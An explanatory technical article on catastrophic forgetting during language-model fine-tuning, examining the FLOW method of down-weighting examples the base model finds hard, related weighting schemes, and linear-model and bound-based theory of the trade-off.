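# The stability-plasticity dilemma in fine-tuning and its cost on the hardest new examples

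## What fine-tuning changes, and how learning and forgetting are measured

The stability-plasticity dilemma is the problem of how a brain or a machine can keep learning new things (plasticity) without losing what it learned before (stability). In large language models, the programs behind chatbots, it arises during fine-tuning, when a model that has already been trained at length on general text is trained further on a smaller body of new material, such as medical questions or a language that the first training barely covered. The model usually gets better at this new task, called the target task, but often gets worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Many methods reduce forgetting, and a good number of them do so by limiting learning from the new examples that the original model found hardest, even though those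 examples may contain the new skill.

### One training step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The base model is the model before fine-tuning, which in several experiments on forgetting has already been trained to follow instructions.

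Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was, and that measure is the loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is

$$\ell = -\ln p.$$

A token with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, at 0.01 it is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss of an example is the average over its tokens.

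The gradient is a list with one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction,

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_i),$$

where θ stands for all the weights, *i* counts the steps and η, the learning rate, sets how long the move is. Each step uses a small batch of examples, and fine-tuning repeats it hundreds or thousands of times. In standard fine-tuning every example counts equally and nothing protects the old abilities.

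Fine-tuning pushes harder on hard tokens than on easy ones, but the gap is proportionally smaller than the gap between their losses. At the model's output, the upward push on the correct token's score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.1. The first push is about ten times the second, although the first token's loss is more than forty times as large.

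The damage to old abilities comes from shared weights, as a network with only two weights can illustrate. Suppose the network multiplies its two inputs by *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. On the old task, the input (1, 1) should give 2, and the weights (1, 1) do that. In a new example, the input (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so only *w*₁ affects the output, and gradient steps raise it from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new example right but outputs 4 on the old one. The weights (3, −1) would give the correct output for both, but training on the new example alone never reaches them because the gradient for *w*₂ is always zero.

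Real networks behave like this on a much larger scale, since almost every weight contributes to almost every answer. Longer training on the new data tends to make forgetting worse. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the mismatch between new and old data: the more consecutive steps a model takes on the new data, the less likely those steps are to suit the old data as well.

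### Where the terms come from

In *Adaptive resonance theory* (2013), Grossberg traces the name "stability-plasticity dilemma" to his 1980 work on how a brain learns quickly without wiping out its past. In adaptive resonance theory, which he introduced in 1976, learning happens when an input matches an existing expectation well enough, and an input that matches nothing gets a new category. Ordinary neural networks have no such spare storage. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed the consequence in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, and then on the 17 sums that involve adding two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% five rounds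 later, and to zero by fifteen rounds. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in models of human memory.

*The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) places catastrophic forgetting on a continuum with the opposite failure, entrenchment, in which early learning becomes so fixed that later material is barely learned. Psychologists encountered entrenchment when they asked why people process words learned early in life faster than words learned late.

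French reports an encouraging 1993 experiment by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington, in which interference disappeared once the network had first trained on random samples from a well-structured domain. Language models are pretrained in much the same way on a far larger scale, yet Riemer and colleagues found severe forgetting even after fine-tuning on very small datasets for relatively few steps.

### Hard examples, and why they are hard

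A training example is hard if the base model's loss on it is high and easy if the loss is low, so the same example can be easy for one model and hard for another. No fixed threshold separates hard from easy. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), whose method FLOW gives easy examples more weight in training, state in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* that they do not quantify what counts as a "small" loss.

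Averaging loss over tokens can hide a single hard token. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with probability 0.9 and the tenth, a name new to the model, with probability 0.01. Its average loss is 0.56. An answer in which every token has probability 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 and counts as harder, although it may contain nothing new. Ranking whole examples can therefore give a different picture of what is hard than ranking single tokens.

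Some evidence links hard examples to forgetting. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) sorted training data by how well the base model had already mastered it. Training on the least-mastered data moved the model's predictions furthest from their starting point and led to the worst performance on questions the base model used to answer well. This doesn't show whether the hard data were worth learning, which depends on why their loss was high.

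| Why the loss is high | Example | What the model misses if training plays the example down |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | The name of a product launched last month | The fact |
| Unfamiliar format | A solution that opens with a phrase the base model never uses | Often little |
| Rare word | An unusual synonym where a common word would do | Little in ordinary prose, a great deal if the target task is a new language |
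| Wrong label | An answer key that marks the wrong option | Nothing; it is better off |
| Conflict with earlier training | The current holder of an office, where the base model predicts the previous one | The correction |

Models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) sorted question-answer pairs by whether the base model already had the answer, then trained on an even mixture of the two kinds. The model fitted the unknown pairs substantially more slowly, and once it had fitted them it was more prone to hallucinate. This harm is separate from forgetting, and it occurs even when the new facts are worth learning. For some target tasks, learning the new tokens is nearly the whole purpose. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two such tasks, invented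 author biographies and instructions in Galician, where the base model lacks the names, vocabulary and grammar.

*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the tokens of a worked solution into capability tokens, such as code and numbers, and style tokens, such as "wait" or "but". Training Qwen3-8B on programming solutions written by a much stronger model lowered its score on the programming benchmark OJBench from 18.75 to 8.73. Training it instead on solutions in which Qwen3-8B wrote the connecting phrases and final answers, and the stronger model wrote only the problem-solving parts in between, raised the score to 25.43. Much of the harm from the stronger model's text therefore seems to have come from its style.

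Wrong labels are the clearest reason to limit how much a model learns from its fine-tuning data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports large drops in both technical performance and safety when as little as 10% of that data was incorrect.

The loss alone doesn't distinguish these cases, because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. If that probability is 0.01, the other 0.99 may sit on a single rival answer, which suggests a conflict, or be spread over hundreds of tokens, which suggests ignorance. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) query the base model several times per item before fine-tuning and distinguish missing knowledge, contradiction with earlier training, inconsistent labels, and rare patterns that got too little practice. They report that different causes need different remedies, whereas a method that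 uses only the loss treats a mistyped answer key and a new medical finding the same way.

### Two measurements

Any study of the dilemma must measure both learning and forgetting. Learning is accuracy on target-task examples that were not in the training data. Forgetting is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's score on benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Prashant and colleagues, for instance, use HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, MMLU for general knowledge and IFEval for following instructions, and report each change in percentage points. Low forgetting proves little by itself, since a model that never trains forgets nothing. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses the term intransigence for an inability to learn new tasks, which strong protection against forgetting can cause.

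Averaging accuracy on the new and old tasks into one score, as Sanyal and colleagues do, can hide how little a model has learned. In their experiments with ResNet-50, an image classifier, standard fine-tuning reached 91.78% on the new tasks but lowered accuracy on the old one from 79.02% to 36.91%, for an average of 64.34. Linear probing, which retrains only the final layer, kept the old accuracy at 79.02% but reached only 76.45% on the new tasks. Its average of 77.73 was the second best of all the methods compared, although Sanyal and colleagues note that it learns significantly less. Someone who fine-tunes a model to get the new skill would not consider it second best.

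Averages within each measurement also hide differences. In one of Prashant and colleagues' runs, standard fine-tuning lowered a model's score by 2 points on WinoGrande and nearly 20 on MMLU. To measure learning, Xue and colleagues turned fine-tuning examples into multiple-choice questions and retested models on the data they had trained on. Across ten datasets, about 15% of the examples remained unlearned after training had converged. These tended to be rare or knowledge-heavy cases, which a good overall accuracy can easily hide.

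A lower score on an old benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that the knowledge is gone. French describes an early test that measures how long a network takes to relearn the old material. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often recovered it very quickly, though not always. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question in models that learn a series of text-classification tasks one after another. Forgetting often looked severe in the model's ordinary output, but a new classifier trained on its frozen internal features recovered most of the old performance. Retraining only the output layer closed about three quarters of the gap to a model that had learned all the tasks together, and 96–99% of it where replay or distillation had protected the model. A drop in benchmark score therefore measures the loss a user would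 notice, which may be much larger than what training has erased.

The same study offers evidence on whether the dilemma is real. Stability and plasticity were negatively correlated in all 150 configurations when measured in the internal features, with an average correlation of −0.74, but the sign of the correlation varied when they were measured at the output. The configurations overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 150 independent tests.

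### The usual protections

Replay mixes examples from the old training data into the new data. In the two-weight network above, training on both examples at once leads to (3, −1), the weights that fit both.

An L2 penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the squared distance between the current weights and the base weights. Moving further from the base model therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the loss on the new data by more than it increases the penalty. Some versions penalise changes to important weights more heavily, but working out which weights matter usually requires old data.

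Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the base weights and trains a small set of additional parameters that modify them. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, these parameters came to less than half a percent of the model's size. Merging them can still change every weight, so Riemer and colleagues consider LoRA just as prone to overwriting old knowledge as full fine-tuning.

WiSE-FT fine-tunes in the standard way, then averages the old and new weights. In the two-weight network, an equal average gives (2, 1). The network then outputs 2 on the new example, where the target is 3, and 3 on the old example, where the target is 2, so it fits neither exactly.

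Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher may be an earlier version of the student, used to limit how much the student changes, or a stronger model that scores the student's answers. Prashant and colleagues note that using a stronger teacher takes a lot of compute and works poorly when the base model gives the relevant answers a low probability, as it does for new facts.

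*MSSR* (2026) rates replay as particularly practical for large models because it changes only the data used in training. Unlike the other families, though, replay needs the model's original training data, which most people who fine-tune do not have because companies that release a model's weights rarely release the data. Riemer and colleagues explain that some of the data is proprietary, some comes from paid annotators and has commercial value, and publishing the rest can raise licensing and privacy problems. Their workaround is to replay openly available web text that resembles what the model probably saw.

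Sanyal and colleagues use the term "data-oblivious" for fine-tuning without access to the original training data. In this setting, practitioners have only the base model and the new examples, and the base model's loss on each new example is one of the few signals they can compute.

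## How weighting by the base model's loss works

FLOW turns the base model's loss on each new example into a weight for that example. Sanyal and colleagues, who presented the method at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, assume that a model forgets because training moves it too far from where it began. Without the old data, they cannot tell which changes cause the forgetting. They therefore give more weight to the examples that the base model already handles well, expecting these to change the model less. Below, "weight" means the number that multiplies an example's loss, and "parameters" means the adjustable numbers inside the model.

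### The algorithm

1. Run the base model once over the new data and record its loss ℓᵢ on each example *i*.
2. Take the median of these losses as the temperature τ.
3. Give each example the weight *w*ᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ/τ).
4. Fine-tune as usual, but minimise the weighted sum below, keeping every *w*ᵢ fixed until training ends.

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The extra cost is one pass through the data without any gradients, plus one stored number per example.

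If an example is a single token to which the base model gave probability *p*, its loss is −ln *p* and its weight is *p* raised to the power 1/τ. At a temperature of 1, the weight equals *p*, so tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 get weights of 0.9 and 0.01.

For language models, Sanyal and colleagues weight each training sequence as a single example, so a hard token can lose much less weight than it would on its own. The earlier ten-token answer with one unfamiliar name has an average loss of 0.56, so at a temperature of 1 every token in it, including the name, gets a weight of 0.57. Weighted separately, the name would get 0.01. When they tested token-by-token weighting, the model failed to learn the target task.

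### Where the exponential comes from

The formula is the solution to a small optimisation problem. Sanyal and colleagues look for weights πᵢ that add up to one and meet two conditions: an easier example never gets less weight than a harder one, and the weight does not pile up on a few examples. They add the second condition because a model that trained almost entirely on easy examples would probably do badly on the target task. The weights they choose minimise

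$$g(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i\,\ell_i \;+\; \tau \sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i .$$

The first sum is the average loss under the chosen weights, and minimizing it alone would put all the weight on the easiest example. The second sum is the negative of the entropy, which measures how evenly the weight is spread. This sum is zero when one example has all the weight and falls to −ln *n* when *n* examples share it equally. A higher temperature τ allows a larger increase in average loss in exchange for a more even spread.

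The weights must add up to one, so the next step is to attach that constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

$$J(\pi,\lambda) = \sum_i \pi_i\,\ell_i + \tau \sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i + \lambda\Big(\sum_i \pi_i - 1\Big).$$

At the minimum, a small change in any πᵢ leaves *J* unchanged, so each derivative is zero:

$$\ell_i + \tau\,(1 + \ln \pi_i) + \lambda = 0 .$$

Solving for the logarithm gives ln πᵢ = −ℓᵢ/τ − (1 + λ/τ). Only the first term differs from one example to the next. The rest is a constant, and the requirement that the weights add up to one fixes its value:

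$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\tau}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_j}{\tau}\right).$$

An exponential is always positive, so no weight can turn negative, and since *g* is convex this is its only minimum.

The algorithm leaves out *Z* because dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change which parameters minimise the weighted loss. It does change the length of a plain gradient step, so a comparison with standard fine-tuning at the same learning rate partly reflects the difference in step length.

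The weights decrease exponentially with the loss because entropy is the chosen measure of spread. Many other decreasing functions would also satisfy the two conditions. If the penalty were the sum of the squared weights instead, the weights would decrease linearly with the loss and could reach exactly zero for the hardest examples. FLOW gives some examples weights very close to zero but never discards one entirely.

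### Five examples

If the base model's losses on five examples are 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, FLOW sets the temperature to their median, 1, which gives the weights in the third column of the table. The other columns show the weights for a lower temperature, a higher temperature, and standard fine-tuning.

| Base model's loss | Weight at τ = 0.5 | Weight at τ = 1 (the median) | Weight at τ = 4 | Standard fine-tuning |
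|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Hardest example's share of the total loss | 0.3% | 6% | 36% | 52% |

In standard fine-tuning the five losses add up to 7.7, and the hardest example accounts for 4 of that. Under FLOW the weighted losses are 0.16, 0.30, 0.37, 0.27 and 0.07, which add up to 1.18, and the hardest example's share drops to 6%. Its share of the loss overstates how much it moves the model, because the push on a token is 1 − *p*. If each example were a single token, the hardest would supply 32% of the total push in standard fine-tuning and about 2% under FLOW.

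The example in the middle now contributes most because ℓ·exp(−ℓ/τ) is largest when ℓ equals τ. With the median loss as the temperature τ, an example of median loss therefore contributes the most at the start of training. Very easy examples have little loss to contribute, and FLOW gives very hard examples little weight.

No weight exceeds 1, so the phrase "upweighting easy samples" in the paper's title is true only in relative terms. Most of the effect comes from reducing the weight of hard examples. The easy ones mainly limit how far the parameters drift. If a step that suits other examples raises the loss on an easy one, that example's gradient grows, and because its weight is close to 1, the gradient pulls the parameters back.

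Lowering the temperature gives easy examples more weight relative to hard ones. At 0.5 the hardest example has almost no weight, and as the temperature approaches zero only the easiest example still matters. Raising the temperature evens out the weights until FLOW becomes standard fine-tuning. Sanyal and colleagues set the temperature to the median loss, a rule of thumb that worked consistently in their experiments, so they call the method essentially parameter-free.

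The rule makes the weights depend only on relative hardness. An example of median loss always gets a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37, and multiplying every loss by ten doesn't change any weight. If nearly the whole dataset is hard, as it would be for a language the base model barely knows, the typical example still gets 0.37 and training can make progress on it. Hard new examples get far less weight when they are a small minority. Suppose most examples are routine questions with a loss near 0.2, and one in a hundred introduces a new drug and has a loss of 2. The temperature is then about 0.2, and the new-drug examples get a weight of exp(−10), or 0.00005. In practice the model won't learn them from this data, although an example with the same loss in a harder dataset might keep a third of its influence.

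### Methods that favour hard examples

An older family of methods uses the loss in the opposite direction. Distributionally robust optimisation, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it, seeks decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in a set of possible ones. In training, a "distribution" amounts to a way of weighting the examples. Qi, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study a version that, like FLOW, uses an entropy term to keep the weights spread out:

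$$\min_\theta \max_\pi \; \sum_i \pi_i\,\ell_i(\theta) - \tau \sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i .$$

Here the weights are chosen to maximise the weighted loss, whereas FLOW chooses them to minimise it. The same Lagrange steps give a weight proportional to exp(+ℓᵢ(θ)/τ). For the five examples at a temperature of 1, the hardest gets 81% of the total weight, compared with 0.9% under FLOW. The formula also uses the current model's loss instead of the base model's, so an example's weight falls as the model learns it.

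Giving high-loss examples more weight is meant for data in which something important is rare. A model can do badly on a class with only a few images and still have a low average loss, and the extra weight corrects that. Qi and colleagues report better results than with equal weights on imbalanced datasets. Sanyal and colleagues started from their formulation when they developed FLOW, but they expect the weights it gives to strongly promote forgetting.

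Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, cover both directions with one formula, which weights examples in proportion to exp(*t*ℓᵢ). A positive *t* gives the robust objective above, *t* = 0 gives equal weights, and a negative *t* reduces the weight of examples with a high loss. Setting *t* to −1/τ gives FLOW's formula, except that Li and colleagues use the current loss and FLOW uses the base model's. In one of their illustrations, they estimate the centre of a cloud of points that has a few outliers. A negative *t* keeps the estimate near the bulk of the cloud, while a positive *t* pulls it towards the outliers. They suggest a positive *t* when the outliers matter and a negative *t* when the outliers are noise, so FLOW treats hard examples as if they were noise.

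Hard-example mining selects examples instead of weighting them. It comes from object detection, where a program finds objects such as cars in a photograph by classifying thousands of candidate regions, nearly all of them background. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) report in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* that the ratio of background regions to objects can reach 100,000 to one. In the mid-1990s Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio dealt with this in face detection by repeatedly adding the detector's false alarms to its training data. Shrivastava and colleagues do something similar at every training step. They compute the current loss on about 4,000 regions from two images, remove near-duplicates, and train on the 128 regions with the highest loss. With one of their networks, this raised mean average precision, the standard score for detectors, by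 2.4 points over the rule of thumb previously used to choose regions. *Trustworthy Deep Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) proves that a form of sampling based on robust optimisation amounts to a principled version of hard-example mining.

Easy examples can be dropped there because they are so numerous and so similar, and nobody is trying to preserve an older skill. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, argue against favoring either hard or easy examples, because high-loss examples are often noisy or less relevant to the task, and easy ones need no further training once the model has learned them. The objection to easy examples applies less to FLOW, which keeps them in training to limit how far the model changes. The objection to hard examples partly supports FLOW, since cutting them also removes some of the noise.

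### Models with a separate output layer for each task

An image classifier usually has a shared body, which turns a picture into internal features, and an output layer with one output per class. A classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has no outputs for a new set of flower species, so its loss on a labelled photograph of one is undefined. Sanyal and colleagues handle this case in four steps.

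1. Freeze the body and train a new output layer on the new data, with equal weights.
2. Compute each example's loss with the frozen body and the new layer, and use the median of these losses as the temperature for the weights.
3. Train the body and the new layer together on the weighted loss.
4. Freeze the body again and retrain the new output layer, with equal weights.

For the old task, the updated body then works with the original output layer.

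In step 2, an example now counts as hard if a single new layer cannot classify it correctly using the base model's features, so the images that most need new features get low weights. The new layer has also just trained on the same images, which can make them look easier than fresh images of the same kind. Step 4 restores hard examples to full weight, but only in the output layer, so the features from step 3 limit how much it can help. Fine-tuning a language model with the basic algorithm includes no such step, so its hard examples keep their low weights throughout.

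### What fixed weights do during training

FLOW sets the weights before training and never updates them. Suppose a sentence in a new language starts with a loss of 4, which falls to 0.5 as the model learns vocabulary from other sentences. Its weight stays at 0.02, even though a sentence that started at 0.5 would have a weight of 0.61. *Which Samples Should be Learned First* (2021) argues more generally that priorities should change during training because loss-based difficulty does, favouring easy examples at first and gradually shifting towards hard ones.

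When the weights are fixed, lowering the loss on any example always lowers the total. This would not hold if the weight depended on the current loss and training took that dependence into account. Each example would then contribute ℓ·exp(−ℓ/τ), which falls as ℓ rises above τ, so training could lower the total by raising the loss on hard examples.

A model flexible enough to fit every example perfectly can reach a loss of zero under both FLOW and standard fine-tuning. For such a model, the weights mainly change how quickly it learns each example. Under plain gradient descent, an example with a weight of 0.018 contributes about one fifty-fifth as much to each update as it would at full weight, so how much the model learns from it depends heavily on when training stops.

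Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, let the weights change. Leaving aside a further term that favours varied data, their weight is

$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{-\lambda\,\ell_i(\theta_{\text{base}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\tau}\right),$$

where λ here is a dial between 1 and 0, unrelated to the multiplier in the derivation. At λ = 1 this is FLOW's formula, and at λ = 0 it favours whatever the current model finds hard. By default Liu and colleagues lower λ steadily from 1 to 0 during training. Halfway through, the weight depends on how far an example's loss has moved from its starting value: examples that have become harder gain weight, and those that the model has learned lose it. Late in training the most heavily weighted examples are those still unlearned, which would include new facts but also any wrong labels the model has not yet memorised.

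### One number for several kinds of hardness

FLOW also cannot distinguish a mislabelled example from a valuable new fact with the same starting loss, but it lowers the weight of both instead of raising it. In the five-example dataset, two such examples with a starting loss of 4 each get a weight of 0.02, and their weights would be equal at any temperature.

Research on noisy labels has met the same problem. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) acknowledges that mislabelled and clean data can be hard to tell apart, but still searches cautiously for correctly labelled examples with large losses, because training on them helps a model generalise. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) created hard and mislabelled examples and found that existing methods either removed the mislabelled ones well or kept the hard ones well, but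 not both. Its own method did both. It measures how far an example's internal features are from the average for its labelled class, which uses more information than the loss contains.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses different information, the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when the model is sure of an answer and high when it is not. The method multiplies each token's loss by the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens, divided by the maximum possible entropy. For example, if the correct token has a probability of 0.01 and one other token has the remaining 0.99, the weight is about 0.02. If 19 other tokens share the 0.99 equally, the weight is 0.99. At a temperature of 1, FLOW's formula gives the correct token a weight of 0.01 in both cases.

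Diao and colleagues also list FLOW among the methods that risk amplifying the harmful gradients from such confident conflicts. That seems mistaken, since FLOW gives a low weight to any example with a high loss. As a result, it suppresses examples where the base model is uncertain along with those that contradict its confident predictions. Entropy separates those two cases, but it does not show whether the prediction or the training label is correct. When the base model confidently predicts a different answer, a misprinted answer key and the name of a newly elected president both get a weight close to zero.

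## What theory shows about the trade-off

Theorists cannot work out on paper what fine-tuning will do to a language model with billions of parameters, so they solve linear models exactly or prove upper bounds that hold for a broad class of networks. Both kinds of result exist for forgetting, and they explain much of what FLOW does and what is lost by using it.

### FLOW in a linear model

Sanyal and colleagues analyse FLOW in linear regression, where the model multiplies each number in the input by one parameter and adds up the results. One setting of the parameters, θ_old, gives every correct answer on the old task, and the base model starts there. A different setting, θ_new, gives every correct answer on the new task. The vector between them is

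$$e = \theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_{\text{new}} .$$

On a new example with input *x*, the base model outputs θ_old·*x* and the label is θ_new·*x*. The model's error is therefore *e*·*x* and its loss is (*e*·*x*)², so the loss depends only on how far *x* extends along *e*.

Suppose a network has two parameters, with an old solution of (1, 1) and a new one of (3, 1), so *e* is (−2, 0). On the input (0, 1), the base model correctly outputs 1, for a loss of 0. On (0.5, 1), it outputs 1.5 where the label is 2.5, for a loss of 1. On (1, 0), it outputs 1 where the label is 3, for a loss of 4. At a temperature of 4, FLOW's formula gives these examples weights of 1, 0.78 and 0.37. The first example gets full weight although it contains no information about what changed between the tasks, and the third gets the lowest weight although it is the most informative.

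Suppose the input features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The average loss on the new task is then the squared distance from θ to θ_new. Its gradient is 2(θ − θ_new), so standard fine-tuning with a learning rate of 1/2 reaches the new solution in one step.

For FLOW, set the temperature to the squared length of *e*. Let *z* be the input's component along *e*, which follows a standard normal distribution. The base model's loss is |*e*|²*z*², so the weight is exp(−*z*²). The pull of the data in any direction is the average of the weight times the squared component in that direction. Without weights it is 1 everywhere. With them,

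$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^2 e^{-z^2}\big] = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{3/2} \approx 0.19 \ \text{ along } e, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-z^2}\big] = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/2} \approx 0.58 \ \text{ in other directions.}$$

The pull drops everywhere because the average weight is below 1, but along *e* it drops to a third of what remains elsewhere. Sanyal and colleagues raise FLOW's learning rate to offset the general drop, from 1/2 to about 0.87. Each step then closes one third of the gap, and after *K* steps

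$$\theta_K - \theta_{\text{new}} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^K e .$$

With the learning rate left at 1/2, about 81% of the gap would remain after each step.

With the same raised learning rate, a step at temperature τ leaves a fraction 2|*e*|²/(τ + 2|*e*|²) of the gap. In practice FLOW uses the median loss as its temperature, which in this model is 0.455|*e*|². Each step then leaves 0.81 of the gap, however far apart the two solutions are. Closing 90% of the gap takes 12 steps, compared with 6 at the higher temperature and 1 for standard fine-tuning.

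### How stopping divides the error

Suppose the old inputs are also uncorrelated with variance 1, and let *e* have length 1. If a fraction ω of the gap remains, the error is ω² on the new task and (1 − ω)² on the old task. The table shows FLOW at temperature |*e*|².

| Training stops after | Gap remaining | Error on old task | Error on new task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps (base model) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
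| 1 step | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 steps | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 3 steps | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 5 steps | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 1 step of standard fine-tuning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest about halfway. FLOW moves through that region slowly enough that training can be stopped there, whereas standard fine-tuning at this learning rate skips over it.

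With enough steps, FLOW also forgets the old task completely. Because θ_new fits every new label exactly, the sample weights do not move the minimum, and all the retention in the table comes from stopping before training converges. Standard fine-tuning would produce exactly the same rows if its learning rate were cut from 1/2 to 1/6.

Other protections reach the same models in this case. Averaging the base and fine-tuned parameters gives a point on the straight line between the two solutions, and so does an L2 penalty. For example, two FLOW steps give the same model as an average with 44% weight on the base model, or an L2 penalty of strength 0.8. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that FLOW reduces to model averaging when the inputs are uncorrelated.

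Their claim for FLOW therefore rests on correlated inputs. They set a correlation of ρ between the input's component along *e* and its component in one other direction. At ρ = 0.5, standard fine-tuning with a learning rate of 1/2 halves the gap at each step, leaving 3% after five steps. FLOW at the same temperature as before leaves 18%, and its path bends away from the straight line. With the best temperature and stopping point, FLOW's total error is no higher than that of the best average, because a very low temperature makes its path follow the straight line as closely as desired. That argument doesn't show how much better FLOW can be. It also gives no way to find the stopping point, since a practitioner without the old data can't measure the old-task error.

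Minimising the total error also favours the old task. Sanyal and colleagues assume that the old inputs vary at least as much as the new ones in every direction. If *s* is the variance of the old inputs along *e*, the total error is lowest when *s*/(*s* + 1) of the gap remains. That is half the gap when *s* = 1 and 90% when *s* = 9. In this model, the solution with the lowest total error is at most halfway to the new solution, so at least a quarter of the new task's original error remains.

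Weighting moves the minimum when no setting of the parameters fits every new example. Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 0. The best value is 0 for three examples and 2 for a fourth, so the base model's squared-error losses are 0, 0, 0 and 4. Standard fine-tuning settles at the mean, 0.5. With a temperature of 4, the hard example's weight is 0.37 and the weighted minimum is 0.22. More training won't bring the parameter closer to 2. In a language model with label noise or limited capacity, weighting would permanently raise the loss on hard examples as well as slow learning.

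Also, the only hard examples in the linear model are those that teach the new skill. None have wrong labels or unfamiliar phrasing, so the model cannot show the benefit that FLOW gets from ignoring bad data.

### An upper limit on forgetting in one step

Prashant and colleagues study real networks with a softmax output, which includes language models. They measure forgetting as the rise in average loss on old data, and prove that one step of plain gradient descent can raise it by no more than

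$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \;\le\; C_1\,\eta\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{B}} \;+\; C_2\,\eta^2\,\mathcal{L}_{B},$$

where η is the learning rate, 𝓛_B is the current model's loss on the batch it is training on, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that do not change during training. They assume that the inputs, the parameters and the first two derivatives of the activation functions all stay within fixed limits. Three quantities then also stay within limits: the gradient of any log-probability (at most *G*), its second derivative (at most *H*), and the rate at which the output scores respond to the parameters (at most *M*).

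**The Taylor expansion.** The first step of the proof asks how much the log-probability of an old answer can change when the parameters move by −η*g*, where *g* is the gradient on the new batch. Expanding to second order gives

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}} = -\eta\,\nabla\log p_{\text{before}}\cdot g \;+\; \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}\nabla^2\!\log \tilde p\;g ,$$

with the second derivative taken at some point between the old and new parameters. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the change is at most η*G*|*g*| + ½η²*H*|*g*|². The average rise in old loss cannot exceed the largest change on any single old answer.

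The next step bounds the length of the gradient *g*. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output scores is *p* − *q*, the model's probabilities minus the target probabilities. Passing it back through the network multiplies its length by at most *M*.

**Pinsker's inequality.** This standard result says that two probability distributions can differ by at most the square root of twice their KL divergence, a measure of how badly one predicts the other. Here "differ" means the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The KL divergence is never larger than the cross-entropy loss, so

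$$\|p - q\| \le \sqrt{2\,\text{loss}} .$$

The average of several numbers' square roots is never more than the square root of their average, so the same limit extends from tokens to sequences and then to the batch, which gives |*g*| ≤ *M*√(2𝓛_B). Substituting this into the Taylor expansion gives the theorem, with C₁ = √2·*GM* and C₂ = *HM*².

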